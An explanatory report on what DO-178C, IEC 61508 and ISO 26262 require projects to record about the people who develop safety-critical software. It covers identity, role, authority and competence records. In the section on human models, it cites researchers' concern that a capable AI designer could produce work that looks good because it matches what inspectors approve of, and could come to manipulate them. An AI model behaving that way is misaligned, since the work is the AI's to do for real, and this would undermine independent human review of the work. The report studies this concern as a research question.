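# Safety-critical software standards and what compliance requires a system to know about the developing organization

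## Process evidence and the concern about models of people

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the code in a flight display, a refinery's shutdown system or a car's brakes. Its developers usually have to satisfy a published standard before it goes into service. DO-178C covers aircraft, IEC 61508 covers industrial equipment and ISO 26262 covers road vehicles. Under all three, assessors judge both what the software does and how people made it, so a project that follows one produces a large body of records alongside the code.

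As an invented example of these records, suppose an aircraft has to warn its pilots as it nears the altitude they have selected. Requirement R-112 is that the alert tone must sound when the aircraft is 1,000 feet or less from the selected altitude. One engineer writes a few lines of code that compare two numbers. Another engineer reviews the code against R-112 and notices that it uses "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", so the tone would stay silent at exactly 1,000 feet. The reviewer files a problem report, the programmer fixes the line, and version 7 of the code becomes version 8. The tests run again (silence at 1,001 feet, the tone at 1,000) and the reviewer signs off version 8.

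The US Federal Aviation Administration's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists 22 kinds of data that DO-178C associates with a project. This one corrected line involves at least seven of them: requirements, source code, test cases, verification results, trace data, problem reports and configuration management records. A *compliance artifact* is any document or data item that a standard requires.

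The passing test at 1,000 feet is *product evidence*, a fact about the software itself. Mathematical proofs are also product evidence, as are coverage figures, which show how much of the code the tests exercised. The review record is *process evidence*, which shows how people developed and checked the software. Deleting the record would not change the software aboard the aircraft. The two kinds of evidence still depend on each other, since a test result is worth little if nobody knows which version of the software was tested.

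*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. It finds that, with few exceptions, the standard's objectives support either the claim that the software is correct or confidence in the evidence for that claim. The objectives for planning, configuration management and quality assurance are in the second group.

### Why testing is not enough

Unlike metal parts, which corrode and wear out at rates engineers can measure, the altitude alert does not wear out. If its comparison is wrong, every copy has the same error and fails whenever it receives the triggering input. In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) call such failures systematic and attribute them mainly to faults in specification and design.

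A tester can still treat the arrival of triggering inputs as random and estimate a failure rate, but demonstrating a very low rate takes too long to be practical. If software fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in $t$ hours of realistic testing is $e^{-\lambda t}$. That chance falls to 5% after about $3/\lambda$ hours, so the tester needs that many hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$. For a rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour, that is 30,000 hours, or about a month on forty test rigs. Habli and colleagues give a figure of $10^{-9}$ per hour for aircraft software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe. Testing to that rate would take three billion hours, which is about 340,000 years on one rig or more than three centuries on a thousand, and a change to the code would cast doubt on the earlier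 results.

Butler and Finelli, in a 1991 paper that Habli and colleagues cite, put the test at one billion hours, or 114,155 years. The two figures differ because they assume different levels of confidence, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. Habli and colleagues report that testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$ per hour. Some case studies suggest that real software has achieved rates below $10^{-7}$, but they used operational data, which are available only after the authority has had to decide.

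The standards therefore ask for a disciplined process instead. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, states that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate. The evidence that good process yields good software is also limited. Habli and colleagues quote the safety engineer John McDermid, who judged in 2001 that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce lower failure rates, though he conceded that this assessment was not conclusive. Habli and colleagues propose an explicit argument from the evidence to the behaviour of the particular product. They also accept that a rigorous process gives grounds for trusting its outputs, such as test results and proofs, which seems the most defensible reading of process evidence. Developers still have to produce the process records, even if the criticism limits their value as evidence.

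### The three standards

DO-178C governs software in aircraft and their equipment. RTCA, a US aviation standards organization, published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues the same content as ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognizes it as an acceptable means of compliance with airworthiness rules, though not the only one. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), from the European regulator EASA, takes the same position. DO-178C remains the base document, and RTCA's *FAA PMC Report* (2026) lists a supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software as in progress. Each standard uses a *criticality level* to set how strict its demands are. In DO-178C the levels run from A, the strictest, to E, which carries no objectives, and depend on the worst effect a software malfunction could have on the aircraft.

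IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions, such as closing a valve when pressure climbs too high. Standards for particular industries are based on it. The second edition (IEC, 2010) is still in force. Voting on the third closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and unlike the aviation levels, these have numerical failure rates. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) lists the permitted rate of dangerous failures for a function in continuous use as between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ per hour at SIL 1, and between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$ at SIL 4. Nobody can test software to the SIL 4 rate, so for software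 a SIL mostly sets the effort required, with stricter requirements on methods, procedures and tools at higher levels.

*Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2012) describes ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), as an adaptation of IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It applies to series-production vehicles other than mopeds. The current edition dates from 2018, and its part on the management of functional safety (ISO, 2018) took effect that December. A third edition is at the working-draft stage. The standard's automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) notes that DO-178C grades software only by the severity of the harm. ISO 26262 also counts exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises) and controllability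 (whether the driver or others could still avert the harm). In the scope of the new draft, ISO describes some requirements as technical and others as process requirements that "demonstrate the capability of an organization". Testing the car's software would not satisfy these process requirements, because they concern the company.

### Links, versions and separate checkers

Three practices run through all of these standards, and they involve people to very different degrees.

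*Traceability* means recorded links between requirements, design, code and tests, in both directions. An assessor can follow the links from requirement R-112 to the code that implements it and the test that exercises it. The assessor can also start from a line of code and find the requirement that justifies it, or discover that there is none. Because the links join technical items, a trace table can be complete without naming anyone.

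*Configuration management* means identifying every item and version, and controlling and recording changes to them. Holloway and Graydon explain that without it, unlabelled versions leave it unclear which item a piece of evidence describes, and problems can go unresolved if nobody tracks the reports. Even the compiler needs a recorded version, because a different one may turn the same source into slightly different executable code. Most of this concerns files, but someone with the authority to approve changes must do so.

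*Independence* is a required separation between whoever makes an item and whoever checks or assesses it, so it is by definition about people. The reviewer of version 8, for example, counts as independent only in relation to its author. The separation required varies with the standard and the criticality level, from a second person to a separate organization.

### Human models, and five kinds of content

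Some AI safety researchers would like the AI systems that do engineering work to have very little information about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of a highly capable AI system that designs a city's transit network, which people then inspect before anyone builds it. If the system has information about transit but not about its inspectors, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it has also learned what inspectors approve of, the design may look good partly because it matches their preferences, and the inspection is no longer an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system with accurate models of people is close to one that can manipulate them, and that such models make the worst results of a programming error more likely. They present these points as reasons for caution, not as a decisive case, and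 they concede that a system without human models is harder to put to use.

A *domain-restricted system* would follow that advice. Its builders limit this kind of AI system to a technical field and keep it from learning much about people or itself. Control software seems to suit such a system, although somebody still has to record who wrote version 8, who checked it and whether the checker was free to object. Van Eikema Hommes defines process safety standards as those that specify what people must do and which roles take part. Lundteigen goes further and treats competent people, clear responsibilities and established procedures as the foundation of functional safety.

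Still, a record that names a person is not in itself a model of that person. "Knowledge" is too broad a term here, so this report divides it into five kinds of content. The report uses this scale to sort the evidence, and none of the standards contains it.

1. An *identity record* consists of labels that show only whether two tasks were done by the same person or by different ones. "P1 wrote version 8; P2 reviewed it" is enough.
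2. A *role record* states which role is responsible for which task: the verification engineer reviews code against requirements.
3. An *authority record* states who reports to whom, who controls resources and who may block a release. P2 might answer to the head of quality instead of the project manager.
4. A *competence record* states a person's training, experience and suitability for a task, for instance that P2 has completed a course in the programming language and has reviewed flight software for six years.
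5. A *human model* is an internal representation from which a system can predict what people believe, want, approve of or will do. A system with a human model of P2 could predict that P2 skims long documents and rarely questions a senior colleague.

The first four are statements that one person can write down and another can check. A very simple program can confirm that P1 and P2 are different labels without representing anything about either person's mind. The fifth is a predictive ability, and it is the one that worries Kumar and Garrabrant. Each kind doesn't necessarily require the ones before it. A project could store P2's training certificate and leave out the reporting lines. A system might also pass along a competence record as a sealed attachment without judging whether P2 is fit for the job.

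### Three tasks

"Producing compliant software" also runs together three tasks that could make quite different demands on a system.

The first is designing the software, which means turning R-112 into a correct comparison and choosing what happens when the altimeter reading is missing. This may require facts about people, since a tone is useless if pilots cannot hear it over the engines. But those facts are about the people who use the product, not the organization that builds it.

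Writing the compliance artifacts (the plans, the trace table, the problem report and the record of P2's review) is a separate job. A system can fill in the review form flawlessly, but the record is false if P2 never read the code. Some of the content therefore has to come from what happened in the organization, whether a person or a system writes it.

The last step is getting the artifacts accepted. Under the FAA circular, an applicant submits a specified part of the data and makes the rest available on request, and the authority may ask for more to substantiate that the project has met its objectives. In Europe, an applicant who prefers another route must persuade EASA that it gives an equivalent level of software safety. In both cases, a person at the authority reads the material, asks questions and decides. Predicting how that person will respond would clearly help an applicant, but it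 may not be necessary.

A system might hold an identity record, a role record, an authority record, a competence record and a human model. Which of these does it need to design the software, which to write the compliance artifacts, and which to get them accepted?

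## What DO-178C asks a project to record about people

DO-178C consists mainly of objectives, such as that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. A project shows that it has met them by producing life cycle data, which the FAA lists as 22 kinds of document and record. *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain* (Holloway, 2015) sorts these into five plans, three standards, six technical artifacts and eight kinds of results and reports. Most describe the software, its files or the tools that built it. Information about people is mainly in the plans, the verification results and the quality assurance records.

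DO-178C does not prescribe a format for these records. According to the FAA, an applicant may package the data in whatever way is convenient, as separate or combined items. A project could therefore keep its labels for people in a separate file, which a system that writes the code would never need to open.

### The life cycle data

In the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, the applicant tells the authority how it proposes to comply. Under DO-178B, the plan had to explain how the project would satisfy the objectives of each process and which organization was responsible, according to Nelson (2003) in *Certification Processes for Safety-Critical and Mission-Critical Aerospace Software*. The name of a company or department is enough, so this is a role record. Projects can add more. The introduction to one sample plan, *Plan for Software Aspects of Certification* (2022), has a heading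 for team members and organization.

The other four plans cover development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance, and also assign tasks to roles. *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from LDRA, which sells software testing tools, adds that the development plan must show separate responsibilities for development and verification. DO-178C also added supplier oversight to the plans. If another company writes the altitude alert, the applicant must describe how it will ensure that company follows the approved plans and standards. This description is a small part of an authority record because it states who oversees whom.

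The three standards are the project's own rules for writing requirements, design and code, such as a ban on certain programming constructs. They contain nothing about particular people, and Level D projects don't need them.

Requirements, design and code are also technical. DO-178C uses "system" to mean only the airborne equipment, not its operators or their procedures. The aircraft's system engineers therefore have to include any facts about pilots, such as how loud a tone must be for them to hear it, in the requirements they give the software team. Other requirements, which DO-178C calls derived requirements, come from the software team's own design choices. For example, the team might decide to ignore any altimeter reading more than half a second old. The team must state the reason for each derived requirement and pass the requirement to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole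 system. In this example, the reason would concern old readings and late alerts, not the motives of the person who chose the limit.

For every review, analysis and test, the verification results state whether each procedure passed or failed. At the two strictest levels, the project must also be able to show who did some of the checking. The trace data do not have to identify people. The links that the FAA describes join only test results, test procedures, test cases and requirements, although the word "origin" might suggest authorship in the DO-178C definition that Holloway quotes, which says information is traceable "if the origin of its components can be determined".

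A problem report needs enough detail for someone to assess the effect on safety or function. If the project leaves a problem open at the end, it must justify doing so in technical terms. The configuration index lists the files and versions that make up the software and explains how to build and load it. A second index does the same for the compilers and other tools. Configuration management records hold the history of changes. Because DO-178C requires protection against unauthorized changes, these records depend on a statement of who may authorize a change, and "The change board approves changes to released code" is sufficient.

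Quality assurance records show whether the project followed its plans. The FAA describes the accomplishment summary as basically a completed version of the certification plan. The summary repeats the assignment of roles and adds how the suppliers complied.

A company has to submit few of its records about individuals to the certification authority. Nelson's list of the minimum data to submit consists of the certification plan, the configuration index, the accomplishment summary, and the verification cases and procedures. The list does not include the record that P2 reviewed P1's code, although the authority can ask to see that record.

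### How the objectives change with the level

| Software level | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 18 |
| C | 62 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 2 |

These are the usual figures, and Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction supports them. It also has 26 objectives at Level D. In the reconstruction, Level B adds seven objectives to those of Level C: three about compatibility with the target computer, three about whether items can be verified, and one about testing every decision in the code both ways. It also adds 13 requirements for independence, raising the number from 5 to 18. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* has the same totals but gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 requirements for independence for Levels A to D, three more at every level. It may be counting the three objectives about liaison with the certification authority, which apply at all four levels,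 as requiring independence, but this is a guess. The lower figures fit the reconstruction better.

DO-178C sets only 9 more objectives for Level A than for Level C, but it requires independence for 25 more. Moving from Level C to Level A therefore largely means having a different person do work that the project already had to do.

According to LDRA, DO-178C requires independent verification only at Levels A and B, so the five objectives that require independence at Level C and the two at Level D all concern quality assurance. If the altitude alert were Level C software, P1 could write, review and test the code, as long as somebody independent handled quality assurance.

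At Level B, independence covers whether the requirements comply with the ones above them, are accurate and consistent, and use accurate algorithms. It also covers whether the source code complies with the detailed requirements, as well as the corresponding tests and three measures of how thoroughly the tests exercised the code. The last two of the 13 objectives concern data files that the software reads. Level A extends independence to 12 more objectives.

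### Who counts as independent

DO-178C defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures objective evaluation. In verification, this means that someone other than an item's developer checks it, or that a tool performs an equivalent check.

The rule applies to each item separately. Let $D(i)$ be the set of people who developed item $i$ and $V(i)$ the set of people who verified it. Independence then requires

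$$D(i) \cap V(i) = \varnothing.$$

P1 and P2 can each write half of the code and review the other half. A program could check the whole project this way from labels alone, but someone who knows the people has to make sure the labels are complete and stable. LDRA excludes anyone involved in developing the item, so a colleague who worked out the algorithm for P1 belongs in $D(i)$ too. If P1 moves to a supplier mid-project and becomes P7 in the records, the program may accept a review it should reject.

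Discussion paper 19 of DO-248C, a companion volume that explains DO-178C, gives the reason for the rule. As LDRA summarizes it, independence stops a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. Suppose a detailed requirement, L-7, is to set the alert flag when the aircraft is "within 1,000 feet" of the selected altitude. P1, who writes the code, takes this to exclude exactly 1,000 feet. If P1 also writes the test, it will check that the flag is unset at 1,000 feet, and the code will pass. P2 might read L-7 correctly and write a test that the code fails. The rule provides a second reading, so nobody has to predict what mistakes P1 tends to make. P2 could still make the same mistake, and comparing labels would not reveal it.

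### The exception for high-level tests

DO-178C distinguishes high-level requirements, such as R-112, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, such as L-7, which are detailed enough to code from. The FAA tells its engineers to check that the person who coded a low-level requirement did not also develop its test cases. At Level B, the check covers tests of whether the code complies with the requirement, and at Level A it also covers robustness tests, which feed the code abnormal inputs.

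As an exception, Discussion paper 19 allows the designer or programmer to write tests based on high-level requirements, on the grounds that developing these requirements is usually more collaborative. P1 may therefore write the test for R-112 but not the test for L-7.

This reason seems fairly weak, since several people can agree on the wording of R-112 and P1 can still misread it alone. Other checks partly make up for this. At Levels A and B, somebody independent has to confirm that L-7 complies with R-112 and that the code complies with L-7, so P1's misreading would have to go unnoticed in both checks. Because of the exception, a program that checks independence needs the identity record to show what kind of requirement each test is based on, as well as who wrote it.

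Data files can involve a third person. If the project stores the 1,000-foot threshold in a file outside the program, that file is a parameter data item file under DO-178C. According to LDRA, a second person verifies the file that P1 created, and another independent reviewer checks that the verification was done properly.

### Tools and organizations

When a tool takes P2's place, the project records the tool's name and version instead of a person's label. If nobody checks the tool's output, the project has to qualify the tool under DO-330, a separate document that DO-178C refers to. Who did what then matters for the tool as well.

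The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, published a paper on one such question, *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024). The objective is to verify that the tool, once installed, does what its users need. For tools at the two strictest qualification levels, the paper concludes that the person who created the verification and validation cases should not be the person who developed the tool. The paper has no official standing, but its interpretation of independence matches that of discussion paper 19, referring to different persons without mentioning different organizations.

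Discussion paper 19 states explicitly that independence does not require a separate company or reporting structure, so P1 and P2 can share an office and a manager. LDRA recommends that an independent team carry out verification and discusses hiring outside firms to do so, but it presents these arrangements as good practice. An identity record is therefore enough to show that verification was independent in DO-178C's sense, and the project doesn't have to describe the organizational relationship between P1 and P2.

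DO-248C cannot add requirements. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that the previous edition offered clarification but no additional guidance, and that the new one also gives a rationale for each objective. Discussion paper 19 therefore only explains the rule. It agrees with the definition in DO-178C, which mentions a person other than the developer but not employers or managers.

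### Quality assurance and the power to insist

Verification checks an item, such as the code for the altitude alert. Quality assurance checks whether the project followed its approved plans and standards. It also includes a conformity review, which confirms, among other things, that the project can rebuild the delivered software from its archived source code. These two quality assurance tasks are the only Level D objectives that require independence.

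For quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to ensure corrective action. Suppose P3, a quality assurance engineer, finds that version 8 went into a release before P2 had reviewed it. Besides being a different person from P1 and P2, P3 must be able to make the project do the review, even if the project manager would rather ship the release.

On authority, DO-178C requires only that quality assurance staff have the power to get problems corrected. No set of labels can express that power, so the project needs some content from an authority record. The quality assurance plan can state it in a sentence, without saying who decides P3's salary or promotion.

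Such a sentence might be true only on paper, for example if P3 reports to the project manager and has learned not to make trouble. An assessor who suspects this can interview P3 or look for past cases in which quality assurance forced a correction. But the life cycle data do not have to include a prediction of whether P3 would stand up to the manager, which would require a human model.

When a project uses suppliers, its record of authority must also state which company answers to which, and for what. The applicant can perform quality assurance on a supplier's work itself or delegate it to the supplier's quality assurance organization. Either way, the FAA expects the applicant to have authorized the supplier's processes and to hold evidence that it evaluated the supplier's quality assurance.

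### What the standard leaves open

AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?* notes that the earlier edition did not dictate a particular development process. The committee that wrote DO-178C had instructions to keep this approach of setting objectives without tying them to a particular technology. Holloway and Graydon even treat DO-178C's activities as suggestions, because an applicant may plan different ones if the authority agrees. The FAA looks for a documented request when an applicant does this.

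DO-178C gives projects the same freedom in how they organize. Its statement of scope excludes the structure of the applicant's organization, how the applicant and suppliers divide responsibilities, and criteria for qualifying personnel. A company of ten people and a manufacturer with thousands can meet the same objectives with different structures, and each describes its own in its plans.

DO-178C excludes personnel qualification, which matters for the scale because it means the standard does not require competence records. A project may well keep P2's training certificates, and a customer or another regulation may demand them, but no DO-178C objective requires P2 to be good at reviewing code. Under the Level B rule, a review by an inexperienced P2 would count, while one by P1 would not, though P1 might know the code far better.

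The standard also leaves open how much evidence is enough. Holloway and Graydon found that for many objectives, neither DO-178C nor DO-248C explains why meeting them is sufficient. They suggest this may account for some of the differences applicants report between assessors. These gaps would make it useful to predict a particular assessor's judgments, but no data item calls for such a prediction.

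Of the requirements for data items, those about writing come closest to needing a human model. Under DO-178C, information should be unambiguous, meaning that its terms allow only one interpretation, with the help of a definition if necessary. For example, the writer has to notice that "within 1,000 feet" could mean two things and replace it with "less than or equal to 1,000 feet," which is clear to every reader. That takes some idea of how readers in general understand words, but not of what P2 or the assessor believes or wants.

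### DO-178C on the five-part scale

The table lists what each data item must contain about the people who make the software. DO-178C does not say where a project must keep its labels, so the table puts each label beside the item it concerns.

| Life cycle data | Identity | Role | Authority | Competence | Human model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for Software Aspects of Certification | No | Organization responsible for each process | Oversight of suppliers | No | No |
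| Software development plan | No | Developers and verifiers | No | No | No |
| Software verification plan | No | Verifiers | No | No | No |
| Configuration management plan | No | Who manages items and changes | Who may approve changes | No | No |
| Quality assurance plan | No | Quality assurance staff | Power to ensure correction | No | No |
| Requirements, design and code standards | No | No | No | No | No |
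| Requirements data | Author, at A and B | No | No | No | No |
| Design description | Author, at A and B | No | No | No | No |
| Source code | Author, at A and B | No | No | No | No |
| Executable object code | No | No | No | No | No |
| Parameter data item file | Author, at A and B | No | No | No | No |
| Verification cases and procedures | Author, at A and B | No | No | No | No |
| Verification results | Checker, at A and B | No | No | No | No |
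| Trace data | No | No | No | No | No |
| Problem reports | No | No | No | No | No |
| Software and environment configuration indexes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Configuration management records | No | Approver of each change | No | No | No |
| Quality assurance records | Checker, at A to D | Quality assurance staff | Evidence of supplier oversight | No | No |
| Accomplishment summary | No | As in the certification plan | Outcome of supplier oversight | No | No |

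## What IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 ask about organizations, competence and culture

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, unlike DO-178C, have requirements on how a company is organized and how competent its staff are. ISO 26262 also has a requirement on company culture. Projects that follow these two standards therefore need records of authority and competence that an aircraft project can mostly do without.

### Responsibility and competence in IEC 61508

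Suppose a company is building a refinery system that closes a valve when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high. Clause 6 in Part 1 of IEC 61508 covers the management of functional safety, which is the safety that depends on such systems working correctly. It requires the company to appoint one or more people with overall responsibility for the system, for coordinating the safety work and for dealing with other organizations that do part of it. The company must also identify every person, department and organization that carries out a safety activity, and tell them what they are responsible for. A record of roles with labels for people is enough, with entries such as "P2 reviews the shutdown logic".

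Clause 6 also requires procedures for tasks such as following up recommendations and analysing hazardous events. One procedure must ensure that everyone with a safety responsibility, including managers and assessors, has suitable training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications. The company must document this competence and keep reassessing it.

A person's experience has to match their duties more closely when a failure would do more harm or the design is newer. Suppose a reviewer, P2, has reviewed shutdown logic for six years, but only for systems with one pressure sensor, and the new system compares three. Someone who understands both designs has to decide whether P2 is suitable, because P2's certificates are not enough to establish that. The company can then record the decision as "P2 may review three-sensor logic, approved by P8". A system that assembles the project's documents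 can copy that line without reassessing P2.

The factors to consider include leadership and decision-making ability, which is the closest clause 6 comes to a person's character. Calling P2 competent implies a weak prediction that P2 will review well, but it doesn't specify which errors P2 tends to miss or what kind of document P2 likes to approve, which is the information that worries Kumar and Garrabrant.

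These management duties apply at every SIL, but the expected effort grows with the level. Lundteigen reproduces a table from the hardware part of the standard in which project management with organizational rules is mandatory at all four levels. The required effectiveness is low at SIL 1 and 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4.

According to a note in the documentation clause of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), each party needs to hold only the information necessary for its own activity. A domain-restricted system that writes the shutdown logic would therefore not need P2's training record, as long as whoever manages competence has it.

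The same clause requires documents to be easy to understand for the people who have to use them. This goes slightly further than DO-178C's rule against ambiguity, because a maintenance technician and a software assessor may need different explanations of the same valve. The writer has to know what each group of readers already understands, but not what individual readers want.

### Who may assess the system

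Clause 8 requires a functional safety assessment, in which independent assessors judge whether the system has achieved functional safety. The assessors must have access to the people involved as well as the documents. Lundteigen describes how this works in practice. The assessors spot-check the main documents, such as the management plan, the hazard analyses and the safety requirements, and look at staff training. They also question people in a workshop or interviews. One or two assessors typically prepare for a few days and spend a day or two on site, and in their report they name who must follow up each finding.

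Lundteigen includes part of a checklist for such an assessment, with twelve questions about design and application software. One is whether the system stays in a safe state until somebody resets it. None is about the developers, which is natural given the checklist's two topics. Information about the developers comes from the training records and the interviews.

IEC 61508 defines three grades of independence for assessors. An independent person takes no part in the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for those activities. An independent organization is separate from the responsible organizations in its management and other resources. The minimum grade for assessing the development of a system and its software depends on the SIL:

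| | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Sufficient | Sufficient in easier cases | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Independent department | Not required | Required in harder cases | Sufficient in easier cases | Insufficient |
| Independent organization | Not required | Not required | Required in harder cases | Required |

If a system has several safety functions, the highest SIL determines the grade, according to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide from an industrial automation company. A second table in the standard covers the other phases, such as hazard analysis, installation and operation, and follows the same pattern but uses the severity of the possible harm instead of the SIL.

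At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the company has to choose between two grades of assessor independence and should explain its choice. The stricter grade is more appropriate if the company lacks experience with similar designs, the system is more complex, or the design or technology is more novel. The standard does not weight these factors. If the refinery valve is a SIL 3 function and the company has built forty similar systems with the same controller, an assessor from another department may be enough. A new controller and three-sensor logic would favour an outside organization. These factors all concern the design or the company's experience with it, so nobody has to guess how lenient an assessor will be to make the choice.

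Certification companies stand to gain from the stricter choice. Intertek (2026), for example, offers to act as the independent organization for SIL 3 and above, although the table allows another department to assess the easier SIL 3 systems.

An independent organization can be part of the company doing the development. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, which reproduces an explanation from the IEC, describes a note to clause 8 that allows this if the internal body has the necessary skills and is separate, in management and other resources, from those responsible for the main development. Some companies may need outside help even to meet the requirement for an independent person, because nobody inside has both the expertise and the independence.

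A program that checked SIL 4 independence only by comparing company names would wrongly reject a properly separated internal body. It needs an authority record showing who manages each group and who controls its resources. This record is more detailed than anything DO-178C requires.

### Safety managers, safety plans and suppliers in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has some management requirements that apply to the whole company and others that apply to each project. Each project needs a project manager with the authority to ensure that the safety work is done. The project manager ensures that a safety manager is appointed to plan and coordinate that work. One person may hold both positions.

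The safety manager maintains the safety plan. For each activity, the plan states its purpose, what it depends on, who is responsible, what resources it needs, when it takes place and what document or other result it produces. In an invented project for a car's brake controller, one entry might read, "In March, P1 analyses how version 4 of the braking software could fail, and produces safety analysis SA-3." Like the plans under DO-178C, this entry needs roles and labels but no information about what P1 is like.

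Carmakers buy much of their electronics from suppliers, so Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires a *development interface agreement* between customer and supplier. In it, the two companies each name a safety manager, divide the activities between them and list the information and documents they will exchange. For example, the carmaker might do the hazard analysis itself and tell the supplier that unintended braking is an ASIL D hazard. The supplier would then design the software and deliver its safety analysis, and the agreement would state who assesses the result. The customer must also evaluate a supplier's capability before choosing it.

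This agreement often has commercial force. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical and electronics industry association, notes that most contracts with automotive electronics suppliers explicitly require compliance with ISO 26262, so a supplier that doesn't comply is in breach of contract. It adds that compliance must be supported by evidence and that verbal statements are not enough. For most of the work, the supplier still needs only the name of the responsible person at the carmaker and a list of what to deliver.

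ISO 26262 has a shorter competence requirement than IEC 61508. It requires organizations to maintain a system that keeps people's competence "commensurate with their responsibilities". A company could satisfy much of this with a competence matrix, for example one that requires reviewers of ASIL D software to have completed two courses and three earlier projects. A program can compare a reviewer's record with the matrix, but an experienced person has to decide what the matrix should require.

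### Confirmation measures and the grades I0 to I3

ISO 26262 uses *confirmation measures* to judge the functional safety a project has achieved. In a confirmation review, a reviewer checks whether an important document, such as the safety plan or a safety analysis, is convincing enough for its purpose. An audit examines how the project carried out its processes, and a functional safety assessment judges the safety of the vehicle system itself. The standard grades the independence of whoever carries out these measures on a scale from I0 to I3. The middle column below follows the explanation by 42how, an automotive technology site.

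| Grade | Who carries out the measure | What a checker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | A different person, if the project carries out the measure, which is only advisable | Who wrote the document and who checked it |
| I1 | A different person | Who wrote the document and who checked it |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior | The same, plus each person's direct superior |
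| I3 | Someone from another department or organization, independent in management, resources and release authority | The same, plus who manages and funds each department and who can release the product |

The grade depends on the measure and the ASIL. For the functional safety assessment, the standard sets no grade at ASIL A, I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. The review of the hazard analysis requires I3 at every ASIL. This makes sense because the hazard analysis determines the ASIL, and an analysis that set it too low would relax the requirements on all later work.

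Each of the three conditions in I3 removes one way to pressure a reviewer. A shared manager could give the reviewer a poor appraisal, someone who controlled the reviewer's budget could cut the time for the review, and someone with authority over the release could overrule the result. IEC 61508's definition of an independent organization also mentions management and other resources, but not release authority.

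### The same review under DO-178C and ISO 26262

P1 wrote safety analysis SA-3 for the ASIL D braking software, and P2 reviews it. P2 had no part in writing it, but both report to M1, the software manager. The review is independent under DO-178C's rule, which requires only that the checker is not the developer. ISO 26262 requires I3 independence for the confirmation review of this analysis. P2's review does not meet I3, or even I2, because P1 and P2 share a direct superior.

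The company might first move P2 to another team, managed by M2. The review would then meet I2 but not I3, because M1 and M2 both work for M0, the project manager, who controls their budgets and decides when the product is ready for release. The review would meet I3 if the company moved P2 to a safety department that has its own head and budget and makes its release decisions independently of M0.

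| P2's position | DO-178C's rule | I2 | I3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same team as P1, under M1 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Another team in the same project, under M2 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Separate safety department | Pass | Pass | Pass |

P1, P2 and the analysis are the same in all three rows, so an identity record cannot tell these arrangements apart. A program can if it also has the reporting lines, the budgets and the release authority. Let $s(p)$ be the direct superior of person $p$. The condition for I2 is then

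$$P_1 \neq P_2 \quad\text{and}\quad s(P_1) \neq s(P_2).$$

Such a formula is harder to write for I3. Everyone in a company answers to the same chief executive, so if that counted as shared management, no employee could reach I3. Since the grade allows another department in the same company, the required separation must stop somewhere below the chief executive. In the second row, M0 is clearly too close. A vice-president who oversees both engineering and safety is more debatable, and somebody must decide that case before a program can apply the rule.

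Neither grade requires predicting how the people will behave. The first arrangement would fail even if M1 were scrupulous and never put pressure on P2, and the third would pass even if the head of the safety department were an old friend of M0 who approved whatever M0 sent over. The standard allows both kinds of error so that an outsider can check the condition on an organization chart.

A supplier with eight engineers may not have a separate safety department and can hire an outside reviewer instead. ISO 26262 also allows a company to depart from a requirement if it has a rationale for why this is acceptable and the rationale has been evaluated under the standard. The independence levels I0 to I3 apply only to confirmation measures. P2's ordinary review of a few lines of P1's code is not a confirmation measure, so their shared manager would not count against it. The detailed authority record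 matters for fairly few important documents.

### Culture as description or prediction

The culture clause in ISO 26262 seems the most likely place for a human model. It requires every organization involved to "create, foster, and sustain a safety culture" that supports functional safety. The 2011 edition defined safety culture as the policy and strategy that an organization uses to support the development, production and operation of safety-related systems. The 2018 definition is more psychological. It refers to lasting values, attitudes, motivations and knowledge in an organization that puts safety ahead of competing goals, and a company can only infer people's motivations, whereas it can print its policy.

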